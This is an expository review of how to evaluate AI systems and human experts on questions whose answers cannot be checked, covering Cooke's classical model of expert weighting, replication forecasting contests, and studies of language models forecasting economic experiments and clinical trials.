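| Chetty and colleagues, job training | 37 | 0.93 |

The typical error in the job training estimates was $2,073 a year, slightly less than the $2,126 for the trials, whose smaller samples make them more prone to chance error. A model like LaLonde's, applied to the same 37 trials, had a typical error of $4,485 from bias alone. Larger samples alone hardly helped. The improvement came from combining long work histories with a model flexible enough to use them.

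Chetty and colleagues do not claim to have removed bias, and their own test rejects that idea firmly. They measure how large the bias tends to be and carry that figure over to programs that no trial has covered. This gives a margin of 1.96 × $2,073, or about $4,060 either way, and if the biases follow a bell curve, such ranges should have coverage of at least 95% on average. An AI system could attach the same margin to its own answer about an untested training program, provided that it used the same method and the program resembled the 37. The margin wouldn't apply to other subjects. Chetty and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with trials of Facebook advertising, where similar methods stayed badly biased because Facebook had chosen whom to show the ads using information that the researchers lacked. (Chetty also leads an organization that uses these methods to invest in training programs.)

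They also found that a good trial can mislead when someone applies its result to other years or cities. A 2013–2014 trial of Year Up United, a training program for young adults, found a gain of $9,627 a year. Estimates from tax records showed a gain of $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 and $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017, with sharp differences between cities. For a site where the true effect is one standard deviation above average, using the trial's figure would give a typical error of $7,050, over three times the error from using the local tax-record estimate. An AI system that always prefers a trial to a non-randomized study would make this mistake.

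### What gets lost in a summary

AI systems can add errors when they restate research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for conclusions that went beyond a study's participants, such as "the drug lowers deaths" in place of "the drug lowered deaths in this group", and for findings that had turned into recommendations. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a conclusion this broad, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts, or 80 when it was prompted to avoid inaccuracies. Claude models overgeneralized least. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of full medical articles as in summaries by human experts.

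Some of these changes are harmless, since a shift from past to present tense may only make a sentence easier to read. But the changes can also remove the most important detail. "Dexamethasone lowers deaths from Covid-19" omits the RECOVERY trial's distinction between ventilated patients and those who needed no respiratory support, and a patient with a mild case who acted on that claim could be harmed. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were true, and the models they tested date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

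Two newer papers suggest where the extra confidence comes from. *Generics in science communication* (2026) finds that two leading models read general statements, such as "exercise improves memory", more broadly than the researchers who wrote them may intend. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields a model rated a paper's main result as stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion, where researchers put more of their caveats. That study covered only one model and a few journals. Still, many papers are behind paywalls, and a system that can read only their abstracts will miss those caveats.

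### Can anyone spot the weak findings?

An adviser could make up for an unreliable literature if it can identify which findings to distrust. People have some skill at this. In SCORE, structured group discussion correctly predicted 76% of replication outcomes and a prediction market 78%, each by its best measure. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.43 between market prices and outcomes.

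SCORE's three automated systems did worse. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* reports that they matched the spread of human judgments modestly well but failed to distinguish findings that replicated from those that did not. This may be partly because their designers built them to predict what experts would say about a claim.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public contest in which teams estimated the probability that each claim would replicate. The score to beat was 0.25, the Brier score for always answering 50%.

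| Round | Claims scored | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, top-rated fifth | Replicated, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Before the second round, teams received the first round's outcomes as training data, and their forecasts improved a great deal. The third round used claims from health behavior research instead of SCORE's claims. The methods still distinguished stronger findings from weaker ones, but their calibration worsened, and the highest-scoring claims replicated much less often than their scores implied. One likely reason is that the replication rate fell from 52% and 55% in the first two rounds to 46% in the third, so teams may have expected too many successes. With 41 claims, chance could also explain some of the drop in calibration. After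 the second round, the Center for Open Science had said that automated forecasts would need Brier scores consistently below 0.20 to be a practical way of assessing research.

Participants in these contests predict whether a known result will replicate, which is easier than predicting the result of a new experiment. Researchers can also repeat the study that the AI system's answer depends on, even though nobody can rerun the town council's decision about tutoring. Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

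## How are human experts tested when the answer will never be known?

Long before they could ask an AI system, governments and companies relied on expert judgments that nobody could verify. They have asked panels how far melting ice sheets will raise sea levels and where in Japan nuclear waste can be buried safely, and they could not wait for the answers to become known. Their methods of testing experts are a natural starting point for testing an AI adviser.

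### Choosing between two experts

Suppose one epidemiologist tells a civil servant that an earlier lockdown would have prevented 23,000 deaths, and another tells her that the model behind this number is unsound. She can't judge the model herself. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over the other. He considered five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, their credentials, their track records, any signs of bias, and how many other experts agree with each.

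Arguments are of limited help to a layperson, because she can't check most of the premises. She may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman accepts answering objections as a sign of greater knowledge, but warns that a skilled debater can look better informed than he is. The sign is even weaker for a language model, which can produce a fluent reply to any objection. Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored reports reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

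Counting the experts on each side can mislead. If an expert is four times as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false, her belief multiplies the odds of the claim by four. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently multiplies the odds by four again, for a combined factor of 16. But someone who would have agreed with the first expert whether or not she was right adds no evidence, however reliable they both are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that this last point does not hold in general, though he agrees that relying on the number of experts is often a bad idea.

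Goldman thought that track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right must know something that other people don't. If a question can never be checked, the expert's track record has to come from checkable questions.

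Some fields have no such records. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen first describes fields where outsiders can see success, as when a mechanic gets a car to start. Outsiders can't judge particle physicists directly, but nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see that reactors work. On a "cognitive island", outsiders can't test expertise either directly or through a connected field, so only experts can recognize experts. Nguyen's most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. People with poor judgment in these fields tend to choose advisers who share their errors, and the advice then reinforces those errors.

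Questions about the father's steroid or England's lockdown are partly connected to questions that can be checked. Medical researchers predict trial results and epidemiologists predict hospital admissions, and outsiders can check both. But an expert could predict every trial correctly and still be wrong about how many patients the drug saved. Checkable predictions are less help in judging whether the government should have locked down sooner, because the answer depends partly on values.

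### What experience can teach

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, known for his work on errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studies skilled professionals such as firefighters, expected to disagree about when to trust expert intuition but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they concluded that an intuition deserves trust if the expert works in an environment with regular patterns and has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. A fire commander's sense that a building is about to collapse can meet both conditions, but a trader's hunch about a share price probably can't, because the price already reflects any public clue. An expert's confidence is a poor guide, since mistaken intuitions can feel as compelling as skilled ones.

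People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein recount the case of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them himself, and their illness then seemed to confirm his intuition.

Doctors also get poor feedback when they try to judge which patients a drug has saved. Most of the ventilated patients in the RECOVERY trial survived under usual care, so a doctor who gave such patients a useless drug would still see most of them survive. After thirty years of this, she would be more confident but no better at telling which patients a drug had saved.

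### Scoring experts on seed questions

In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke has developed since the late 1980s, experts answer test questions alongside the real ones. There are usually about ten of these "seed questions", all from the experts' own field. The experts don't know the answers, but the tester does or soon will. For each question, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. She should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the lowest value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) explains how the scoring works.

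The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has given probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. Suppose that of 10 true answers, 2 fall below her range, 3 in its lower part, 3 in its upper part and 2 above it. The observed shares are then 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Cooke measures the mismatch as

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seeds, sᵢ is the observed share in each interval and pᵢ is the probability that the expert gave it. The sum is known as relative entropy, and it is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly. For this expert the result is

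20 × (0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln(2/3)) ≈ 6.2

If her probabilities were right, this quantity would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a mismatch of 6.2 or more about 10% of the time. Her calibration score is that p-value, 0.10, and a higher score is better.

A simple count of misses would judge the expert more harshly than Cooke's score does. Her ranges should have contained 90% of the answers, but they missed 4 out of 10. If the ranges were sound, four or more misses would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time. Cooke's score also considers how the answers divide around her middle estimates, and they split perfectly, with five on each side.

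An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so Cooke adds an information score. This is the relative entropy between the expert's distribution and a background distribution, often flat, that spans all the experts' answers. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a flat background, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. The score doesn't depend on the true answer, so anyone can raise it by giving narrower ranges.

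The weight of each expert is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The tester picks the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the seeds, then averages the experts' distributions using these weights. Here are three invented experts who all clear the cut-off, with ranges of the widths just described:

| Expert | Answers below, in the lower part, in the upper part, above | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
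|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wide ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 59% |
| B, narrow ranges | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.12 | 36% |
| C, narrow ranges | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 | 5% |

B and C differ by one answer, but that extra miss cuts the calibration score by a factor of seven. The differences in real panels are far larger. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts, and found that the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in those studies were statistically accurate. These were professionals answering questions about their own field, so credentials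 alone are weak evidence that an expert's ranges are reliable.

### The dispute over performance weights

Weighting experts by performance beat simple averaging in 32 of the 33 studies, but the comparison used the same seed questions, whose answers are known, that had set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested the method on other questions by leaving out one seed at a time, setting the weights with the rest and predicting the missing answer. In a preliminary look at 14 studies, performance weighting did better in 9, which could easily be chance. Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to answer each question honestly. Cooke guarantees only that honesty gives the best expected score over a long run of questions.

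Cooke (2008) called performance on other questions "the most important issue raised by Clemen". His main reply is that leaving out one seed question at a time biases the test against performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If we leave out one of the tails, the remaining tosses favor the first expert by four to one, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%, even though the toss to be predicted is a tail. Leaving out one of the heads likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%.

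Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and averaged the results over every such split. They judged each method by calibration multiplied by information. Performance weighting won in 26 of the 33 studies, and if the two methods were equally good, there would be only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of so many wins. An earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, which tried nearly every possible split in 62 studies, had also favored performance weighting. (By Goldman's standard, it matters that Cooke was testing his own method.)

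Performance weighting won because its ranges were narrower. On the held-out seeds, the weighted answers were about twice as informative as the simple averages, but their calibration scores were only about 75% as high. Colson and Cooke regard this as a small loss because calibration scores within a single panel can differ by a factor of 10,000. That seems fair when later events will show whether a range was too narrow, but when they never will, the case for the simple average is stronger than the 26 wins suggest. In a study of surgical procedures, performance weighting did worse on average, whatever share of the seeds was used to set the weights.

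All of these tests use results on some seeds to predict results on others. Colson and Cooke acknowledge that researchers can rarely observe the answers to the questions they consult experts to answer. Researchers can never observe the answer to a counterfactual question, so the weights depend on the assumption that experts who did well on the seeds are also better on that question.

### Judging experts without any answers

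Other methods focus on how a group reaches its judgment. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, experts write down their own estimates, discuss them with a facilitator, and then agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. In IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts answer privately, discuss the group's answers and answer privately again, and the facilitator combines the final estimates. Discussion can bring out evidence that only one expert knew about, but it can also lead the group into a shared mistake, which nobody would detect without seed questions. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues report general agreement that structured groups can reduce bias. Researchers still disagree about whether to weight the members by performance.

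The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index measures expertise from the answers alone. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau based it on an idea from the statistician William Cochran. They reasoned that an expert should give different answers to different cases but the same answer when a case is repeated. The index divides the variance between answers to different cases (discrimination) by the variance between repeated answers to the same case (inconsistency).

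Suppose three doctors estimate the chance that a steroid saved each of three surviving patients, and they see every file twice. Suppose also that the true chances, which nobody knows, are 20%, 40% and 60%.

| Doctor | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | 19, 21 | 39, 41 | 59, 61 | 800 | 2 | 400 |
| Steady and backwards | 59, 61 | 39, 41 | 19, 21 | 800 | 2 | 400 |
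| Erratic, right on average | 10, 30 | 30, 50 | 50, 70 | 800 | 200 | 4 |

The doctor who ranks the patients in reverse order gets the same index as the one who is right, and 100 times the index of the erratic doctor, whose answers are correct on average. Any fixed rule would pass, even one based on the patients' height, because the formula doesn't include the true chances. The index is more useful for ruling experts out, because if a doctor gives widely different answers about the same file, at least one answer must be badly wrong.

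### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Some answers become known eventually, so testers can wait for them. Kahneman and Klein described long-term political forecasting as impossible, citing Tetlock's earlier finding that experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Newer evidence is less bleak. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues took forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 and scored them in 2022. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions break away.

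| Averaged over all three periods | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Brier score, borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| False alarms among forecasts above 50%, nuclear weapons | 23% | 45% |
| False alarms among forecasts above 50%, borders | 24% | 27% |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly did better than other forecasters. They also beat a rule that always gave the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Everyone's errors grew with time, 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. So expertise may help with one question and not with another in the same broad field, and nobody can tell which from a title such as "foreign policy expert".

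The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988, including 4 proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. At 25 years, only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions had ended in a change. The results show that some forecasters can have skill at this range, but they don't establish how common it is.

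Tetlock and colleagues also checked how much the scores depended on how history happened to turn out. In 1997 the proliferation specialists had put the chance of nuclear war within 10 years at 5%, and the other forecasters had put it at 13%. No war came, and the specialists' Brier score on the nuclear war questions was 0.01, against 0.06 for the others. If war had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have looked worse, with 0.85 against 0.73. One rare event can't show which group had the better estimate. The two groups gave almost the same chance of nuclear war by 2097, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group has the better record doesn't help us choose an answer.

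### When the expert is a language model

A seed question works only if the expert doesn't already know the answer. This is easy to arrange with a volcanologist but hard with a language model, because its training data may include the answer. A model that has memorized the results of a hundred trials could give narrow, accurate ranges for all of them and still be unable to estimate what an untested policy would have done. The tester therefore needs results that are unpublished or came out after the model's training cut-off, and has to block web searches during the test.

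On the other hand, a model can answer thousands of seed questions, while a busy expert will answer ten. If the expert who scored 0.10 had shown the same pattern over 100 seeds, the mismatch would be 62 instead of 6.2, and the p-value would be less than one in a trillion. At 10,000 seeds, even a model whose 90% ranges covered the true value 88% of the time would get a calibration score close to zero. Cooke handles tests of different lengths by scoring everyone as if they had answered the smaller number of seeds. For a model, it is simpler to report coverage itself, and there would be enough data to report it separately for drugs, schools and job training. As with SCORE's replications, though, correlated errors would make thousands of answers less informative than the same number of independent ones. The score also applies only to the version of the model tested and the instructions it was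 given.

Repeating a question is also easier with a model, since it need not have memory of its earlier answer in a new conversation. But the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is even less meaningful for models. If the operator sets a model to give identical output each time, inconsistency is zero and the index is infinite, whatever the quality of the answers.

Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-LLM-SCM*, tested language models as a source of effect sizes. They took seven networks of causes and effects, on subjects including food security and consumer spending, for which researchers had already estimated the strength of each link. They described each variable and its direct causes to a model, with units and plausible ranges, and asked for an equation that gave the size of each effect. They ran each of four models 25 times on every network, at the setting meant to make output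 most repeatable.

Three of the four models still gave varying answers. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was more consistent but less accurate. On the food security network its error was 0.45 in every run, while GPT-5.4's error varied somewhat and averaged 0.11. An index based on consistency would have scored the less accurate model higher.

The answers also depended on what the models were told about causes. Yamaoka and colleagues made four altered versions of the spending network, each with one false link. Three models made larger errors with all four. GPT-5.4's error fell, for no obvious reason, but it ranked the effects by size less accurately in three of the versions. So if a user asks what a policy would have done and mentions a cause that played no part, the model may give a different estimate for the real causes.

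These results don't show how well the models would estimate the effects of real interventions. The "true" values were estimates researchers had fitted to data, and an experiment might have given different ones. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4. Yamaoka and colleagues also collected single numbers rather than ranges, and left the calibration of models' stated uncertainty for later work. A 2025 method by Bynum and Cho produces distributions by sampling a model's answers for each variable in a given causal diagram, but a distribution can be too narrow, just as a person's range can. A tester could check calibration by asking a model for Cooke's three values for the effects that new trials are about to report, then counting how many results fall inside the ranges.

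## How well does AI predict experiments it has not seen?

The most direct way to test an AI system's estimates of effects is to ask for them before the experiments' results become public. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) did this with six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Vivalt gave the models plans that economists had posted in a public registry before running their experiments. The models forecast the effects, and Vivalt compared their forecasts with the results in papers released after each model's training cut-off. The experiments covered subjects such as AI tutoring in schools, support for job seekers and rewards for using less electricity at peak times.

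### From research plan to scored forecast

Vivalt started with 100 candidate papers and kept 39 whose results first appeared in 2026 and whose plans were detailed enough to forecast from. All but two used random assignment. Claude Opus 5 wrote questions from the plans without access to the papers, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing offers would change a shop visitor's chance of buying something. Most questions were excluded before the final sample.

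| Questions remaining | Number |
|---|---|
| Written from the plans | 14,103 |
| With a matching result in the paper | 5,307 |
| With a result that converts into SD units | 3,171 |
| About a treatment effect | 3,068 |
| With a close enough match between question and result | 1,519 |
| After removing those on how an effect varies with a continuous measure | 1,459 |

About one in ten questions were kept, and those came from 36 papers. The reviewers who decided whether a question and a result matched did not see the forecasts, so they could not have favored questions that the models got right.

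The record covers only effects that researchers planned to measure and then reported, from experiments they described well. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plan was longer, although this varied between models. A civil servant who describes a policy in two sentences gives an AI system much less information than these plans did, so its errors will probably be larger.

### How large were the errors?

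GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 SD, which is less than one point on a school test whose scores have an SD of 15 points. Answering every question with the mean effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082 SD. These figures cover only the 21 papers released since May 2026, with 862 questions, because Astra's training data run to the end of April. The next table gives the mean squared error on the same papers, weighting every paper equally.

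| Forecaster | Stated training cut-off | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Mean effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |

The errors are small partly because the effects were small. Forecasting zero every time would have given a mean squared error of 0.040, and Astra's forecasts reduced that error by a little under half. The mean of the other papers is also a crude baseline because it gives the same answer to every question, though it uses results that no forecaster could have had at the time.

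A tougher comparison is with earlier studies of the same treatment and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrollment. Vivalt left out one paper at a time from a collection of 635 evaluations from 2020 and predicted its result from the rest. The median error was 0.093 SD. Effects in that collection were larger than in the newer papers. After Vivalt rescaled them to match, the mean squared error was 0.035, compared with 0.021 for Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

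Even a perfect forecast of the true effect would miss the reported result, because every experiment contains chance error. To remove that part, Vivalt averaged

(forecast − reported effect)² − (standard error)²

over the questions with a known standard error. This lowered Astra's mean squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so about two fifths of it was noise in the experiments. The square root of 0.0145 is 0.12 SD. In the earlier example of the town council, the one available study of tutoring had a standard error of 0.15. If the council's program resembles those in Vivalt's sample, a forecast from Astra would be at least as informative as that study. The forecast could still be far off, because a few papers with very large errors account for much of the 0.12.

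### Did the ranges contain the results?

Vivalt also asked each model for the 10th and 90th percentiles of every effect, which together form an 80% range. For five of the six models, coverage (the share of measured effects that fell within the range) was between 74.7% and 82.9%. GPT-5.1 had coverage of 65.3%, and was the only model for which Vivalt could statistically rule out 80%. With so few papers, the test can't distinguish true coverage of 75% from 80%.

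Vivalt sorted the questions into five groups by the width of the forecast range, and errors were generally larger in the groups with wider ranges. The central forecasts slightly exaggerated the differences between effects. Among the May papers, when one of Astra's forecasts was 0.10 SD higher than another, the reported effect was only about 0.086 SD higher on average.

These ranges describe what a study would report, including its chance error, whereas the council wants to know the true effect. If errors follow a bell curve, Astra's figures imply an 80% range of about 0.20 SD either way for a reported result and 0.15 for the true effect. Ranges for reported results can have good coverage even when ranges for true effects do not, because a model might overestimate the noise in experiments and underestimate its own uncertainty about the effect, and the two mistakes would cancel out. Very large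 experiments would reveal this problem because they have little chance error.

### How leaked answers inflate a score

These results would mean little if the models had already seen the answers. Suppose a model forecasts no better than the mean of the other papers, with a mean squared error of 0.035, but has memorized the results of 40% of the papers. Its error would be 0.6 × 0.035 = 0.021, the same as Astra's.

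Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, describe several ways for answers to leak. Stated training cut-offs are only a rough guide. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cut-off of October 2023, and its usual answer was that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the instructions gave its cut-off as November 2023, it produced the correct date, November 15. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October.)

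Search tools can leak answers even when the tester restricts results by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize among pages dated before October, when the committee announced the winner. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021, someone might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model asked this in 2025, by a tester who already has the answers, can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published test set were trivial for this kind of reason.

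Vivalt's models had no web access while forecasting. Vivalt also searched seminar abstracts, slides and news reports for early disclosures, and excluded any paper that had one. Finally, the models had to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the 39 papers but flagged some from papers already excluded, so this check can catch at least some leaks.

The weak point in Vivalt's test of Astra is that the papers begin the day after the model's training cut-off. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing a model on events after its release, or at least a few months after its stated cut-off. However, the older models had longer gaps between cut-off and papers, and they still did well. GPT-5.1's training data end 15 months before the first paper, yet its mean squared error over all 36 papers was only a little more than half that of the benchmark mean.

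Vivalt also removed each model's most accurately forecast papers one at a time, up to about half the papers, and each model still beat the benchmark on the rest. A model whose only advantage was having memorized 40% of the papers would fail this test. Some plans included pilot results or other numerical hints, which are fair to use but make forecasting easier. Without those papers, Astra's mean squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the benchmark.

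### Survey experiments and human forecasters

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published a test in *Nature* in 2026 that covered more experiments but used GPT-4, a model from 2023. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 effects. They had GPT-4 simulate how a cross-section of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and took the difference between the simulated groups as the forecast. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts.

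Some of the results could have been in GPT-4's training data, so the team looked separately at studies that had not been published or posted by its training cut-off. The correlation remained high. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), covered 476 effects and reported correlations of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies.

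A high correlation can hide errors of scale. If three treatments have effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD and a model forecasts 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, the correlation is 1 even though every forecast is double the true effect. GPT-4 overestimated effect sizes, so its forecasts were better for ranking treatments than for estimating the size of their effects. Simulating people also carries the risk that their answers are realistic but the model gets the treatment's effect wrong.

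The correlations were weaker in a second collection, which covered 606 effects from 15 megastudies, experiments that each compare many treatments at once. Pooled expert forecasts did about as well as the AI there, so those effects may have been harder to predict.

The largest record of human forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, where researchers collect predictions of their results before releasing those results. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analyzed the 53,298 forecasts for the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects, but their average forecast was a good guide to the actual result. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but specialists had no advantage in their own field. Higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy.

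DellaVigna and Vivalt suggest correcting for these faults by shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to people with good records, much as Cooke weights experts by their answers to seed questions.

Averaging many experts' forecasts makes them much more accurate. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, an earlier test with 15 treatments, the average forecast of 208 academic experts had a correlation of 0.77 with the results, and 96% of the individual forecasters were less accurate than that average. A council can rarely consult that many experts. If an AI system matches the average forecast, it will usually be more accurate than the one expert the council could have consulted instead.

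Vivalt compared the newer models with simple rules and earlier studies, not with people answering the same questions. The models gave wider ranges on harder questions, which bears on which of a single model's answers to trust. This can't be directly contrasted with the finding that people's confidence was misleading, because that finding is about which forecasters to trust.

### Predicting clinical trials

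Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, asked models to predict the results of randomized drug trials from their registered descriptions. Most questions asked whether patients on the drug would do significantly better than the comparison group on a given outcome. The later of the two test sets had 857 questions from 240 trials with no public results before the end of August 2025.

The table shows balanced accuracy on that set. This is the average of the accuracies for each possible answer, so a model that always predicts yes scores no better than chance. The simple neural network was trained on features such as enrollment and trial phase from several thousand earlier trials.

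| Question | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Simple neural network | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better than the comparison? | 73.7% | 73.7% | 67.6% | 50% |
| Did the trial meet its endpoint? | 58.2% | 57.9% | 67.8% | 50% |
| Better, worse or no different? | 64.5% | 49.6% | 85.9% | 33% |

The language models did better on the first kind of question, which made up 77% of the set, than on the other two. The figures for the third kind are imprecise because there were only about 50 such questions. Giving the models the results of similar earlier trials helped only slightly and inconsistently, partly because they failed to allow for differences between trials. One small model, Qwen2.5-14B, based its forecast for a trial called MIRACLE on an earlier trial called MARVEL, although MIRACLE enrolled the patients whom MARVEL had excluded.

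The team checked for leakage with unusual care. It used AI systems to search the web and medical databases for any trace of early results, then checked 50 trials by hand, spending up to four hours on each. The hand check found a trace for only one trial, a blurry photograph of a conference poster that the lead investigator had posted on LinkedIn, and the team dropped that trial.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens without protection against leakage. Claude Opus 4.5's training data ran to August 2025, so it may have included results from the earlier test set, whose cut-off was January. On questions about meeting an endpoint, the model's accuracy was 80.2% on the earlier set and 57.9% on the later one. The researchers see leakage as a possible reason why it outranked other models on the earlier set. But the accuracy of GPT-5, which they treated as free of leakage on both sets,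 fell almost as much, from 77.6% to 58.2%, so most of Claude's drop probably has another cause, such as harder questions.

Other evidence suggests that models do recognize published trials. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (2026) tested whether three models could tell if cancer trials had succeeded, in some cases from only the article's DOI, the code that identifies it online. The models did better than chance with the DOI alone. A DOI contains nothing about the drug, but it can reveal the journal, which may offer a clue.

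*CT Open* doesn't measure calibration, because the models picked an answer without giving a probability. Predicting whether a trial will succeed is also a different skill from estimating how much a drug helps, because success depends on the trial's size as well as the drug. A larger trial can detect a smaller effect.

*Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) does score probabilities, from a specialized model that reads text about each trial. The benchmark gives every trial the average success rate in the data. (It has a slight advantage, because the average includes the trials used for testing.)

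| Trials | Brier score, model | Brier score, average rate | Log loss, model | Log loss, average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 0.163 | 0.187 | 0.637 | 0.565 |
| Phase 2 | 0.238 | 0.218 | 0.956 | 0.629 |

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, averaged over questions, and lower is better. It penalizes confident mistakes severely. A forecast of 1% for something that then happens scores 0.98 on the Brier score but 4.6 on log loss. In Phase 1 the model did better on the Brier score but worse on log loss, which suggests that most of its forecasts were good but a few were confidently wrong. Those few mistakes may matter more to a patient or a regulator than a good average. In Phase 2 the average rate did better on both measures.

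### Forecasting world events

AI systems have a longer record of predicting events such as elections and conflicts. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, people and models estimate the probabilities of events that haven't happened yet, so no training data can contain the answers. In its 2024 results, as reported in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) had a Brier score of 0.096, where lower is better, and the general public scored 0.121. Leading models scored between 0.122 and 0.136, depending on whether they could see a crowd's forecast.

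In a July 16, 2026 post that Vivalt cites, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had likely caught up with superforecasters on ForecastBench.

Such comparisons are harder to interpret when a model can see other people's forecasts because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, it can match a crowd by copying it. Copying is a sensible way to forecast an election, but a model can't copy a forecast of what tutoring would have done in a particular town, because no crowd has made one.

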